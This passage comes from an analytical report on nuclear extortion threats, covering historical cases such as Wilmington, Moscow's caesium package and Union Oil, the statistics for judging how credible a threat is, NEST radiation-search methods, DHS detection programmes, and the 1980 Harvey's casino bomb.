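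The Wilmington author asked for much less money than the New York author, and less than the $200,000 demanded in the Boston letter of 1974, although he was the only one of the three known to have any nuclear material. Los Alamos took the small demand as a sign that his threat was real and that he was acting alone. Three cases are too few to establish that threats with modest demands are more credible, and a hoaxer who heard of such a rule could ask for less.

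The more useful difference between the Wilmington and New York cases is in what the authorities could verify. The Wilmington manager settled the main question by checking whether two cans were missing, while scientists in the New York case had to infer a stranger's abilities from a sheet of paper. A letter can now be even weaker evidence of its sender's abilities, because AI systems can write a fluent one for someone who understands none of it.

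### The programme after 1979

The programme later became the Nuclear Assessment Program. When Reed described it in 2013, it was still centred at Livermore and still used the same three tests and two teams for every message. The government has released some of the old assessments, including the Wilmington telex, but Reed and Richelson give no figures for how often the two teams have disagreed or how accurate their judgements have been.

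No letter that the assessors dismissed is known to have come from someone with a working bomb. This record is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of their skill, because dismissing every bomb threat unread would have produced the same record so far.

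## What the record of threats since 1970 shows

People in the United States have made at least 100 nuclear extortion threats since 1970, and perhaps 350. As far as anyone knows, none of these people had a nuclear device. This is good evidence that a typical threat is a hoax, but much weaker evidence that the next one will be. The published totals don't all measure the same thing, and a few of those who made threats did have radioactive material.

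### The published counts

The most careful count is probably the list of 103 extortion events from 1970 to 1993 in Richelson's book on NEST, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as previously unpublished. Richelson also gives a total of more than 100 threats and incidents that NEST evaluated between 1974 and 1996, but this seems to include events in which nobody demanded anything. In August 1980, for example, Greenpeace members protested by leaving a barrel of uranium mining waste and a Geiger counter outside the White House. A NEST team took the barrel apart and found no radioactive threat.

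Only a dozen of the cases up to 1996 led to a deployment. Richelson's summary describes the others as hoaxes, but a deployment did not mean that the threat was genuine. The dozen included the Union Oil search of 1975, where there was no bomb.

Press figures are harder to reconcile. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1986 that the FBI had investigated more than 70 cases and that NEST had responded to 20. That is more than Richelson's dozen deployments, so "responded" presumably includes cases where the scientists only gave advice or prepared to travel. According to The Week's *Stopping nuclear terror*, NEST responded to about 125 calls between 1975 and 2000, and all but 30 were hoaxes or unsubstantiated. In another version of these figures, NEST received 125 warnings and responded to 30. The second version seems more likely, because 30 substantiated threats would be far more than in any other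 account.

The largest total comes from Reed, who wrote in 2013 that there had been some 350 domestic threats since 1970, "virtually all" of them hoaxes. He counted claims to have a stolen weapon, an improvised nuclear device or a radiological dispersal device, as well as threats to attack a reactor. The government does not seem to have published a later total.

If Reed and Richelson used the same definition, threats rose from about four a year before 1994 to about 13 a year afterwards. Alarm about smuggling in the 1990s and terrorism after 2001 might have caused such a rise, but Reed may have used a broader definition. Even so, he must have left out many threats. Jenkins counted 240 bomb threats at American nuclear facilities between 1969 and 1975 alone, so a list of every threatening call to a nuclear plant would probably be far longer than 350.

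### Cases with real radioactive material

The best-documented American threat that was not a hoax came from the Wilmington extortionist of 1979, who had stolen low-enriched uranium. There may be others. The Week reports that NEST said several of its calls were blackmail attempts by people who worked in the nuclear industry, but would give no details. Such people are worth taking seriously because they may have access to the material they claim to have.

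The best-known foreign case took place in Moscow in 1995, during Russia's war against separatists in Chechnya. Shamil Basayev, a Chechen commander, had seized more than 1,000 hostages in the Russian city of Budyonnovsk that June. According to Kolesnikova's *Case study*, he spent the summer and autumn threatening new attacks if Russian military operations continued. On 14 October he showed reporters a container that he said was radioactive, and claimed four more like it were hidden around Russia.

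On 21 November, Basayev gave an interview to Elena Masyuk of the Russian television channel NTV and showed her a spot on a map of Moscow's Izmailovsky Park. Two days later she went there with a radiation meter and dug out of the snow a yellow package containing caesium-137, a radioactive material common in medicine and industry. According to the Associated Press' *Radioactive Material Uncovered In Moscow Park*, Basayev said in the interview that the Kremlin should consider it his contribution to "disarmament". This was presumably a joke about the ceasefire agreement, under which the rebels were supposed to give up their weapons.

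The package was not very dangerous as it stood. Russia's security service later told American diplomats that the caesium had an activity of between 10 and more than 50 millicuries and might have come from equipment for finding flaws in metal, according to a chronology in the Federation of American Scientists' *1996 Congressional Hearings* (1996). Kolesnikova gives the emergency ministry's reading as 600 microroentgens an hour at one metre. A person who stood at that distance for a whole day would have received roughly as much radiation as people normally get from natural sources in a few weeks, though holding the package for hours would have been much more harmful.

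Officials used a network of sensors to check the rest of Moscow for high radiation levels, as Reeves describes in *Nuclear stunt strikes fear in heart of Russia*. They found no other hot spots, according to Associated Press' *No More 'Hot Spots' Found In Moscow*, and the interior minister said the container was "not dangerous in any way". But Basayev claimed that his followers had hidden two similar parcels in Moscow, packed in explosives. He said they could create "mini-Chernobyls", according to Los Angeles Times' *Chechen's Fear Tactics Strike at Russia's Heart* (1995). In December he displayed another container and threatened to blow it up in water or in the air.

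Basayev proved that he had radioactive material by giving up only one weak source. This made his claims about the others more believable, and officials could not disprove those claims by examining the source he had surrendered. He does not seem to have won any concession, but the container put the war back on Russian television.

A more harmful case in the Moscow region that year involved no known threat. According to Johnston (2007), in *Zheleznodorozhny criminal radiological act, 1995*, someone put a 1.3-curie caesium source in the door pocket of a truck. It was roughly 25 to 130 times as strong as the one in the park. The driver sat beside it for five months before anyone found it, and he later developed a serious bone marrow disease.

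Specialists later defused a bomb containing radioactive material beside a highway near the Chechen town of Argun, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. A Chechen security official said the bomb would have caused many casualties, but a roadside bomb without radioactive material can also do that.

### How these cases differ from a bomb threat

None of this material could have produced a nuclear explosion. Frontline's *Izmailovsky Park* explains that caesium-137 is not fissile. It is also much easier to get than plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Kolesnikova writes that Chechnya had a radioactive waste site near its capital and more than 20 other places with radioactive material, including hospitals and factories, and that the federal government lost effective control of them during the fighting.

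The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of incidents in which radioactive material has escaped official control. It contains 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* adds that 359 of the incidents were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and that most of the lost or stolen material consisted of radioactive sources from industry, medicine and laboratories. In 2024, only three of 147 incidents were in the trafficking or malicious-use group, according to the IAEA (2025).

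The database includes contaminated scrap metal and, as BusinessLive's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024) notes, scams, so these figures are not counts of extortion threats. But they show that an analyst should treat a claim to have caesium less sceptically than a claim to have a bomb.

A few criminals have had material suitable for a bomb, but the known ones were trying to sell it. The Federation of American Scientists chronology lists 2.72 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Czech police seized in Prague in December 1994, and 363 grams of plutonium seized at Munich airport earlier that year. Neither amount was enough for a typical bomb. People who steal such material may usually prefer selling it to demanding a ransom. If so, extortion letters are a poor guide to how much of it criminals have.

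### What no devices in 350 threats permits

If every threat has the same probability, *p*, of coming from someone with a real nuclear device, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no real device in *n* threats is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1 per cent, a run of 350 threats without a real device would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. If *p* were 0.5 per cent, such a run would happen about 17 per cent of the time and would not be very surprising.

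Statisticians often set the upper limit at the largest *p* that would still produce a run of *n* threats with no real device 5 per cent of the time. This limit is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 350 threats it is 3/350, or about 0.9 per cent. The record is therefore consistent with any rate from zero up to about one real device in 117 threats, and the true rate could be far below that limit.

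The limit depends heavily on which cases are counted. With Richelson's 103 events, it rises to 2.9 per cent. With only the dozen cases that worried officials enough to deploy NEST, it is about 22 per cent (the shortcut is inaccurate for so few cases). The dozen may be a better comparison for a very convincing letter, but they are too few to rule out much.

The two assumptions are also wrong. The threats differed: the Orlando boy had a drawing, while the Wilmington extortionist had uranium. If both kinds of case are averaged, the estimated chance that a threat is real will be too high for someone like the boy and too low for an employee with access to nuclear material. The chance has probably also changed over time, because thieves took bomb material from former Soviet facilities in the 1990s and some terrorist groups tried to buy it.

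The threats were also not independent. One person may send several letters, and a news report about one threat may prompt others. Analysts learn less from ten letters inspired by the same television programme than from ten unconnected ones. If the 350 threats were equivalent to only 100 independent cases, the upper limit would be about 3 per cent.

There is some doubt about the count of zero real devices. Nobody has publicly reported finding a device, and none has exploded, but an extortionist who had one and lost his nerve would look exactly like a hoaxer. This has probably never happened, because a bomb is so hard to make, but it cannot be ruled out.

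### From the record to a single letter

An analyst assessing a threat letter needs a starting probability that the threat is real and a way to adjust it for what the letter contains. Bayes' theorem makes the adjustment by multiplying the starting odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that someone with a device would send such a letter divided by the probability that a hoaxer would.

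Suppose the starting probability is 1 in 350, which is a reasonable assumption for an example, though the record does not establish it. Laplace's rule of thumb, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives almost the same answer, 1 in 352. A probability of 1 in 350 means odds of 1 to 349. If a real holder is 20 times more likely than a hoaxer to send the letter, the odds become 20 to 349, and the probability is 20/369, or about 5 per cent.

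A threat letter backed by quite strong evidence would still be a hoax about 19 times out of 20. But the remaining 5 per cent chance of a nuclear bomb in a city would alarm most mayors.

The result depends heavily on both the starting probability and the factor of 20. For the same letter, a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 gives a result of 0.2 per cent, while the upper limit of 0.9 per cent gives about 15 per cent. The factor of 20 is even harder to defend than the starting probability. Analysts can estimate from hundreds of hoax letters how often hoaxers include a competent drawing, but they have to guess how often someone with a real device would, because they have no letters from anyone known to have had one.

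They also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. An employee who knows a serial number will probably also be able to describe the storeroom, so multiplying by 20 for each detail would exaggerate the danger.

### When a search is worth its cost

The cost test for responding to a letter gives the lowest probability of a real device at which a search is worth the money. If a search costs $2 million and, if the device is real, has a one-in-ten chance of averting a $100 billion loss, that probability is $2 million divided by $10 billion, or 1 in 5,000.

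The starting probability of 1 in 350 is about 14 times higher than this threshold of 1 in 5,000. On these numbers, the government should search even before anyone has read the letter carefully. The record alone cannot justify ignoring a threat. To bring the 95 per cent upper limit down to 1 in 5,000, the United States would need about 15,000 threats without a real device, which would take about 1,800 years at the average pace of Reed's count, roughly eight a year.

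This does not mean that NEST should have searched 350 times, because evidence about a particular letter can bring the probability of a real threat below the threshold even though the record alone cannot. If the starting probability is 1 in 350, assessors need evidence that is about 14 times as likely to come with a hoax as with a real threat. A design that could not work might be enough, as might reliable confirmation that no suitable material is missing. Assessors look for this kind of evidence in the credibility assessment, which tests resolve, feasibility and practicality.

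The chance that a search will succeed matters just as much. In 1986 an international task force on nuclear terrorism warned that NEST would face a "virtually impossible task" finding a shielded weapon hidden in a city, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the chance of success were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, the threshold would rise to 1 in 50. Searching Union Oil's named properties, which took 40 people three days, could be worth the money even when searching all of Los Angeles would not be.

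The calculation also applies to only one response at a time. Introducing Jenkins and Lauder's papers, Sokolski quotes Vice President Dick Cheney's argument that the government should treat even a one per cent risk of a terrorist bomb as "a certainty". A one per cent chance would easily justify a $2 million search in the first example. It would not necessarily justify evacuating a city, which could kill people and cost far more, but knowing for certain that there was a bomb would. Officials who treat a small probability as a certainty lose information they need to choose between these measures.

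### Secrecy, copycats and attackers who send no message

Secrecy makes the record hard for outsiders to check. Richelson notes that NEST was fairly open with the press in the mid-1990s but became more secretive after September 2001. A government might also want to hide a real device it had found, to avoid panic or imitation. But such a discovery would have involved many police officers, scientists and officials, and it would be surprising if none of them had mentioned it in fifty years. Smaller cases, such as a company quietly paying a blackmailer, could more easily be missing.

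Some of the secrecy is justified because publicity may produce copycats, who also distort the statistics. If one threat in 350 were real and news coverage inspired another 350 hoaxes, the average chance that a threat was real would fall to 1 in 700. The danger would be the same, but searchers would have more threats to investigate. A falling proportion of real threats can therefore result from more hoaxes, even if just as many people have a bomb.

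The hijackers of September 2001 made no demand beforehand, so counting threat letters is almost no help in estimating the danger from such attackers. According to a report on clandestine nuclear attack, reproduced by the website OODA Loop, the capability the government had built since the early 1970s could deal effectively only with "certain very limited scenarios", presumably including a letter that names a place to search.

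After the September 11 attacks, the government looked for bombs without waiting for a threat letter. The Week reports that NEST moved teams to key cities right after the attacks, and that in October 2001 intelligence agencies warned of a nuclear or dirty bomb aimed at Manhattan. No such bomb is known to have existed, so secret intelligence, like anonymous letters, can produce false alarms.

Searching for nuclear material without a threat message also has drawbacks. SourceWatch's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team* quotes a 2005 magazine report that the FBI and NEST had been secretly monitoring radiation at more than a hundred Muslim sites in the Washington area, including mosques and homes. Officials had no letter to narrow the search and had apparently chosen sites by the religion of the people who used them.

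### Whether the record is reassuring

The record is fairly reassuring about ordinary extortion. Hundreds of people have tried it in the United States, and the only one known to have had nuclear material had uranium that was useless for a bomb. Basayev had fighters, money, a proven willingness to kill and access to abandoned nuclear sites, yet he left a weak caesium source in Moscow. This supports Jenkins's view that the threat of a terrorist bomb is overblown and suggests that the difficulty of getting bomb material stops almost everyone.

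The opposing argument is that a good record can lead governments to assume that nothing will change. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1986 that a few terrorist groups could make a nuclear bomb but were unlikely to, because of constraints on their behaviour. According to the National Academies, the analysts relied largely on the historical record and their assumptions about terrorists' incentives, and their view held for most of the next fifteen years. The 2001 attacks then showed that some groups did want to kill as many people as possible. The analysts had read the earlier cases correctly, but those cases were a poor guide to al-Qaeda.

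Roecker (2025), in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, argues that attention to nuclear security has fallen to its lowest point in decades, with governments preoccupied by rivalry between states. He works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns on the subject, so he has an interest in raising the alarm. But his concern is reasonable, because guarding bomb material is probably one of the main reasons nobody has ever carried out a nuclear extortion threat. The record is therefore a poor reason to relax security.

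Richelson compares NEST to insurance that may never be needed, and argues that if the team had not existed in 2001, the government would have considered creating it essential. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who would abolish the team because of the hoaxes. However, NEST can prevent a loss only if it finds the device in time, whereas an insurer can usually pay a valid claim.

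## Searching a city for a hidden device

NEST can stop a bomb only if its searchers get close enough to detect it. In a city, that may mean reaching the right street or even the right building. The equipment has improved a great deal since 1974, when the team sent to search Boston never reached the city, but distance still limits what it can detect.

### What a detector can pick up

Plutonium and uranium are radioactive, so a bomb gives off radiation even in storage. This radiation includes gamma rays and neutrons, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials*. Gamma rays are high-energy photons, similar to X-rays. Neutrons are the particles that drive a chain reaction, and plutonium releases some even when no chain reaction is occurring.

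Many search vans use sodium iodide crystals to detect gamma rays. A gamma ray that hits the crystal makes a tiny flash of light, a sensor turns the flash into an electrical pulse, and the instrument counts the pulses. Physics Today's *Detecting illicit radioactive sources* describes personal detectors about the size of a mobile phone that work in much the same way. The vans have also carried neutron detectors filled with helium-3, a gas that reacts with neutrons.

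A searcher who gets a high count knows that there is more radiation than usual, but not what is producing it. Each radioactive material emits gamma rays of particular energies, so an instrument that measures those energies precisely can usually identify the material. Germanium detectors do this very well, but they are expensive and need cooling to very low temperatures. It therefore makes sense to search with simpler detectors first, then use germanium detectors to identify anything found.

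Radiation detectors constantly pick up radiation in a city. Soil, brick and granite contain small amounts of uranium, thorium and radioactive potassium, and cosmic rays add more radiation. This natural background varies from street to street. Hospitals also use radioactive materials, patients carry them home after some scans, and factories use them in gauges.

Some radioactive sources are very unusual. *RAP Regional Updates* (2026), from the Nevada National Security Sites (NNSS), records a call about a pacemaker that a hospital in Orlando had removed from a patient. The hospital suspected that it ran on Soviet plutonium-238, which is used as a power source but not in bombs. The patient had carried the pacemaker for decades, since surgeons in Kiev implanted it in 1992.

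Neutrons are more suspicious because few occur in the natural background. But some commercial equipment also emits them, and in 2005 one such source led American officials to search ships at sea.

### Why distance matters so much

Fetter, Frolov and colleagues found in *Detecting nuclear warheads* (1990) that neutron or gamma counters could detect ordinary, unshielded nuclear weapons at tens of metres. That range is enough to check a truck or a small building from outside, but far too short to check a neighbourhood from one spot. Their figure is for state-made weapons, and an improvised device might be easier or harder to find.

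A detector's range is short because radiation spreads out in all directions. At a distance *r*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*r*², so a detector of fixed size catches a share proportional to 1/*r*². A source that adds *S* counts a second at one metre adds *S*/*r*² at *r* metres, so doubling the distance cuts the signal to a quarter.

The time needed to notice the source rises much faster. Suppose the background produces *b* counts a second. In *t* seconds the detector records about *bt* background counts, but radioactive decay is random, so the total typically varies by about √(*bt*). The source has to add clearly more than this random variation, say *k* times as much:

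*St*/*r*² ≥ *k*√(*bt*), which gives *t* ≥ *k*²*br*⁴/*S*².

The required time therefore rises as *r*⁴, and doubling the distance makes the measurement take 16 times as long.

Suppose the background is 100 counts a second, a source adds 20 at 10 metres, and the searchers set *k* at 5. They need 6.25 seconds to detect the source at 10 metres. At 20 metres the source adds only 5 counts a second, and they need 100 seconds. At 40 metres they need 1,600 seconds, or nearly 27 minutes.

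Even counting for those 27 minutes might not reveal the device. At 40 metres the source adds only 1.25 per cent to the background, which can easily vary by more than that from one end of a street to the other. A longer count averages out the random variation, but searchers also need to know the normal background at that spot to tell whether the extra counts come from a bomb or a granite wall.

A moving van has less time to detect the source. If it passes 10 metres from the source in the example, it is reasonably close for about 20 metres of road, so it can drive no faster than about 7 miles an hour to get the 6.25 seconds it needs. At 20 metres from the source, it would have to drive slower than one mile an hour. Air and walls also absorb some of the radiation, which the formula does not account for.

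A larger detector helps, but getting closer to the device helps more. Making the detector four times as large cuts the required time to a quarter, because it collects more of both signal and background. To work at twice the distance in the same time, it has to be 16 times as large. Large detectors are therefore worth putting in vans, but the case for sending people with small detectors inside buildings is even stronger.

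The searchers could save time by choosing a lower *k*, but this would cause more false alarms, each of which takes time away from the search. With *k* at 5, chance alone sets off an alarm about once in 3.5 million readings, or once in 40 days for a detector that takes one reading a second. With *k* at 3, the same detector gives more than 100 false alarms a day.

### How a search proceeds

Searchers first try to narrow the area. A demand letter, an informant or a seized document may point to a district or a building. NEST has practiced by looking for mock weapons containing real radioactive material. According to HSToday's *NNSA Conducts Background Aerial Radiation Assessment Survey of Boston Area*, its search times in these exercises are classified and depend partly on the intelligence it receives.

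Aircraft can map a city's normal background radiation. HSToday describes a planned survey of about 25 square miles near downtown Boston, in which a helicopter would fly a grid at about 150 feet and 80 miles an hour, in daylight only, for about four days. New York City has roughly 300 square miles of land, so one helicopter would need about seven weeks to cover it at that rate. A government would therefore want to have the map before it receives a threat with a deadline.

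At 150 feet (46 metres), the helicopter is near the limit of the detection range that Fetter and colleagues gave, and it passes a building in a few seconds, so it is better at finding strong sources or widespread contamination than at finding a bomb in a basement.

The early successes in aerial searches came in much emptier places than cities. In 1970 a test missile launched from Utah went astray and came down in Mexico with radioactive cobalt-57 in its nose cone. NNSA's *In Honor of National Aviation Week, A Brief History* (2025) describes the cobalt as two small pellets embedded in tungsten. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, aircraft found the nose cone while flying at 300 feet and 200 miles an hour, and scientists began to wonder whether they could find a terrorist's bomb in the same way. But the nose cone lay in a sparsely populated desert, with few other radiation sources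 that could be mistaken for it.

In the 1978 search for the Soviet satellite in Canada, some fragments gave off lethal levels of radiation. The search still took nine months and covered 15,000 square miles, according to the Bulletin. Reed gives an area about three times as large.

Searchers work through the area in vans and on foot, trying not to attract attention. They once carried detectors disguised as briefcases or lunch bags and listened to the readings through earpieces. Richelson records that by February 1978, Los Alamos had also described a suitcase neutron detector that would fit in any vehicle. Today, according to the Bulletin, a searcher looks like any pedestrian wearing a backpack and staring at a phone.

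If a reading is unusually high, the searchers use a more precise instrument to identify the material. They send the result to scientists at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, who are on call at all hours, so a weapons scientist doesn't have to fly to every hospital that sets off an alarm. The first people on the scene may come from the Radiological Assistance Program, which has teams in nine regions of the United States. Reed says the laboratories also receive readings from police, fire and customs officers. If the scientists think the source may be a device, a specialist team comes to disable it.

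### Union Oil in 1975

In an extortion letter dated 3 November 1975, "Fision" told Union Oil's president, Fred L. Hartley, that there was a bomb on the company's properties. This claim made NEST's job unusually manageable, because the searchers had a list of places to check and presumably the owner's permission to enter them.

NEST searched the company's offices and found no device. The searchers carried detectors hidden in business-style briefcases, which let them walk through the buildings without alarming the staff. They could also get close to any hidden device, where a few seconds at each spot could be enough to detect it.

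The FBI caught the author, and a court convicted him. The search did not identify him, but it gave officials a better reason than their own scepticism for believing the properties were safe. The search was also one of NEST's first real deployments, and Reed says it helped the team establish its procedures.

The extortionist had supplied the list of places, however, and he could have lied. Someone with a real bomb might name one company's buildings and hide the bomb somewhere else. That would be odd if he wanted Union Oil to feel threatened, but officials could not rule it out by searching Union Oil's buildings.

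### Radiant Angel, 2001 to 2005

In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, the CIA told President George W. Bush about a report from a source codenamed Dragonfire. According to the source, terrorists might have obtained a nuclear weapon from the former Soviet Union, and it might be on its way to New York. The government began an operation called Radiant Angel to find and disable the weapon.

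Earlier accounts suggested that the search lasted a few weeks and ended when the CIA learned that the report was wrong. The Bulletin's article, which uses declassified details, says it lasted almost four years. Jay Tilden and Dallas Boyd, who wrote the article, worked for the NNSA, so they were well placed to know but also had an interest in making NEST look good.

At first the FBI and NEST searched around the clock in inconspicuous vehicles called K-Vans. Most carried sodium iodide detectors for gamma rays and helium-3 detectors for neutrons. When either reading passed a set threshold, the crew called in a second van, which used a germanium detector to measure the energies of the gamma rays and sent the data to the national laboratories.

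Most of the work was monotonous driving around places where someone might hide a bomb. Stephen Musolino of Brookhaven National Laboratory was one of the "targeteers" who chose the places to search, using the internet and intuition. They began with obvious choices such as self-storage units, warehouses and shipping companies, and their list eventually passed 900 targets across much of the city. When the searchers finished the list, they started it again.

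Searching the same places again was sensible because the weapon, if it existed, might have arrived after the last visit. But this left the search with no clear point at which to stop. An extortion letter usually sets a deadline, and officials can relax somewhat once it passes without an explosion, but the Dragonfire report gave no date. The searchers never got a seriously worrying reading, and the operation gradually shrank.

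How much reassurance officials can take from an empty search depends on how likely the searchers were to find a device that was there. If *p* is the probability of a device before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would detect it, the probability after an empty search is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose *p* is 1 in 350, the starting figure used earlier for a threat letter. If a careful search of a few buildings would find a device nine times out of ten, finding nothing reduces the probability to about 1 in 3,500. If a search of a whole city would find it one time in ten, finding nothing reduces the probability only to about 1 in 390, even though the search could take a hundred times as much work.

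The published account of Radiant Angel does not give enough information to estimate *d* reliably. The search list had nine hundred places, while New York has about a million buildings, and a van in the street may be too far from the back of a warehouse to detect a device there. The search might well have found a weapon in one of the places on the list, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the city.

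### The container from Sri Lanka

In late 2005 a radiation monitor at a seaport in Sri Lanka went off as a shipping container passed. The United States had installed such monitors at many foreign seaports after September 2001. The neutron count rose while the gamma count fell. Either a shielded plutonium weapon or an ordinary commercial source made of americium and beryllium could cause this pattern.

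The container had left port on one of as many as six ships before anyone tried to investigate it. Officials suspected from the start that it was a container of scrap metal bound for Mumbai. Indian authorities said they had inspected that container and found it clean. If so, the suspect container was on one of the other ships, two of which were heading for New York.

The National Security Council formed a task force, and the government used satellites to locate the ships at sea. David Hoagland, a former Navy SEAL working as a NEST contractor, coordinated the searches. One team boarded a ship before it reached Hamburg, and others intercepted the two New York-bound ships off the East Coast. The Coast Guard did not say why it was inspecting them, and the NEST staff wore polo shirts to avoid frightening the crews.

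They found nothing, but "there was no sigh of relief," Hoagland said, because the source was still missing. American officials, who had doubted the Indian inspection all along, persuaded India to look again. With more suitable equipment, the inspectors found a discarded americium-beryllium source of the kind used to map underground boreholes.

Tilden and Boyd conclude that the system, although improvised, essentially worked. That is a fair assessment of how it found the source, since the alarm was genuine and the officials' first guess was right. But the monitor could not stop the container from leaving port, and searchers went after the wrong ships because of a faulty inspection. If the container had held a weapon bound for the United States, the delay could have mattered a great deal.

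The case also shows why officials should be careful about calling something "clean". The Indian inspectors had the right container in front of them and missed the source. NEST probably had better equipment in Los Angeles and New York, but its searches that found nothing were also only as reliable as the instruments and the people using them.

### How much a search depends on intelligence

In all three cases, the searchers relied on outside information to decide where to look. The Union Oil extortionist named a company, and a monitor and shipping records narrowed the 2005 search to six ships. The New York warning named only the city, so the searchers had to guess at locations within it, and they were still working through their guesses years later.

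A good tip can speed up a search more than almost any improvement in detectors. If an informant could have cut the list in New York from 900 places to nine, the search would have gone a hundred times faster. NEST would have needed detectors a hundred times as large to get the same gain. Extra teams would help more than larger detectors, but they would also need vehicles, training and scientists to judge their alarms.

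Intelligence can also send searchers after a device that does not exist, as Dragonfire apparently did. Vague warnings have continued. *Dirty Bombs and ICE Cold Clashes* (Arcand, 2026) describes a congressional hearing on 18 November 2026 at which members asked about a CNN report of a possible Iranian plan to use a dirty bomb in Washington. The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, said that much of the reporting was "largely aspirational" but that the bureau took it seriously. A search based on a warning like that would face the same problem as Radiant Angel, because searchers would know the city but not where in it to look.

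### Surveys before public events

NEST does much of its searching at events where nobody has made a threat. The Bulletin says the team protects about a dozen major events a year, such as the Super Bowl and presidential inaugurations. An older HSToday article counts more than 100 deployments a year, most of them radiological searches, but that total seems to include smaller jobs for the police.

In the weeks before an event, helicopters map the natural background radiation and the known medical sources. If a searcher in the crowd then gets a high reading, NEST can compare it with the map and avoid mistaking radiation from a nearby hospital for a bomb. An event is also much easier to search than a city because the searchers know the place and date in advance.

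These surveys are done openly. NNSA (2026) announced in January that it would fly over the San Francisco Bay Area from 2 to 4 February, before the Super Bowl on the 8th. The Environmental Protection Agency flies similar missions, including some over Dallas for the 2026 World Cup, and the city warned residents about the low, noisy aircraft (Dallas Express, *EPA conducts low altitude flights over Dallas ahead of 2026 World Cup*). Some surveys are not tied to a single event, such as the repeated flights NNSA (2025) planned over Las Vegas through the rest of 2025 and into 2026.

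NNSA's *NEST* (2026) reports that the team worked in all 11 American host cities during the 2026 World Cup, often while covering other events, including the Independence Day celebrations in Washington for the country's 250th anniversary. The agency also scheduled flights over South Florida for 3 to 5 November that year, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Holds Low-Altitude Helicopter Flight Ahead of G20 Summit*. The agency had recently replaced its air fleet with three new aeroplanes and two new helicopters.

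NNSA's article is publicity, and its answer to whether the team could cover so many events is "a resounding and patriotic yes." The deployments do show that NEST can keep teams working in many cities over several weeks. They did not test whether those teams would find a hidden bomb, since there was presumably none to find.

### Police detectors and the reviews of them

NEST is too small to watch every city, so the federal government also equips local police. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the main programme, Securing the Cities, which pays for equipment such as wearable radiation detectors and for training in how to use it. An officer wearing a detector on an ordinary patrol may come close to a source that nobody knew to look for, which partly makes up for missing intelligence.

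DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* reports that the programme worked with more than 675 partners in 14 high-risk urban areas in 2025. A separate programme, which lends detection equipment and staff, carried out 132 operations in 43 states and territories. These figures measure the department's activity but don't show whether the officers it trained could find a hidden source.

Independent reviewers have complained about this gap for years. In 2019 the GAO found that DHS did not fully track how cities spent the programme's money or how well they performed. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration has gutted programs aimed at detecting weapons of mass destruction* (2019) reported cuts to exercises and to "red team" tests, in which people playing the attackers try to beat the defences. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the changes had undermined the national detection network.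 Such tests matter a great deal because no real devices are available to measure the network against.

The most recent independent review of the programme appears to be GAO's *Nuclear Terrorism Prevention* (2024). It credited DHS with strengthening the programme, partly by communicating better with its regions, which then numbered 13. But DHS still had not clearly told the regions how it would measure their performance, which makes it hard for a police department to know whether it is ready to find a device.

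The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which the GAO reviewed, no longer exists. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, reports that the department's 2026 spending act led to the office's closure, spread its staff and duties around the department, and replaced its assistant secretary with a civil service coordinator. Legis1, a legislation-tracking site, also reports the closure and calls it a major concession to the administration.

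Coyle thinks some of the moves make sense. Customs officers already work at the borders and ports, so they are well placed to run the radiation monitors there, and the federal emergency agency already trains local responders. But he expects the subject to lose influence within the department, because a coordinator has less sway than an assistant secretary. That seems likely, particularly in arguments over money, but it is too early to say whether detection on the street will get worse.

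The arrangement may not last long either. According to AFCEA, an association for the defence electronics industry, the administration's budget proposal for 2027 includes a separate office for countering weapons of mass destruction inside the department's cybersecurity agency. It would continue to fund Securing the Cities.

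## Disabling a booby-trapped device after the 1980 Harvey's casino bomb

Once searchers find a device, someone has to disable it. The clearest real test of this in an extortion case came in August 1980 at Harvey's Wagon Wheel, a casino hotel beside Lake Tahoe in Stateline, Nevada. The extortionist had left a working bomb in plain view, though it contained dynamite and no nuclear material.

At about 5:30 on the morning of Tuesday 26 August, a night supervisor noticed a large grey steel box outside the telephone exchange on the second floor. According to Higginbotham's *A Thousand Pounds of Dynamite* (2014), which is based on court documents and interviews, two hired men had wheeled it through the front doors under a cover marked "IBM" so that it looked like computer equipment.

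A three-page typed letter lay beside the box. The writer claimed that the box held 1,000 pounds of TNT and would explode if anyone moved or tried to open it. He told the management to evacuate the area and demanded $3 million in used $100 bills, delivered by helicopter within 24 hours. In return, he would reveal how to set the switches on the outside of the box so that a crew could take it somewhere else to explode. He wrote that the bomb could not be disarmed, "not even by the creator".

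Parts of the letter were nonsense. The writer misspelled and misused the Richter scale, and the box looked slightly too small for the 1,000 pounds of TNT he claimed. But X-rays showed wiring where he had said it would be, and some he had not mentioned. Bill Jonkey, the FBI agent in charge at the scene, reasoned that nobody would build something so elaborate around a harmless filling. If investigators had judged the threat by the letter alone, they might well have found it less credible because of its bad science.

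### What the extortionist was offering to sell

Late on Tuesday, Jonkey and his supervisor asked the casino's owner, Harvey Gross, whether he would pay. They pointed out that the instructions would come by post and could be slow to arrive, and that at least four people would have to carry the bomb out, relying on what its builder had told them. If he was lying or had made a mistake, they would all die. The agents thought the best place for the bomb to explode was where it stood. Gross refused to pay.

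The Harvey's bomb posed the enforcement problem in an unusual form. Most extortionists can at least promise not to use the weapon if the victim pays. This one had left his bomb in the victim's building with a timer running and claimed that he could no longer stop it. That made the threat more believable, because he could not back out, but it also meant that he had much less to offer in return for the ransom. The guests and staff had already left, so the most Gross could buy was a chance of saving the hotel.

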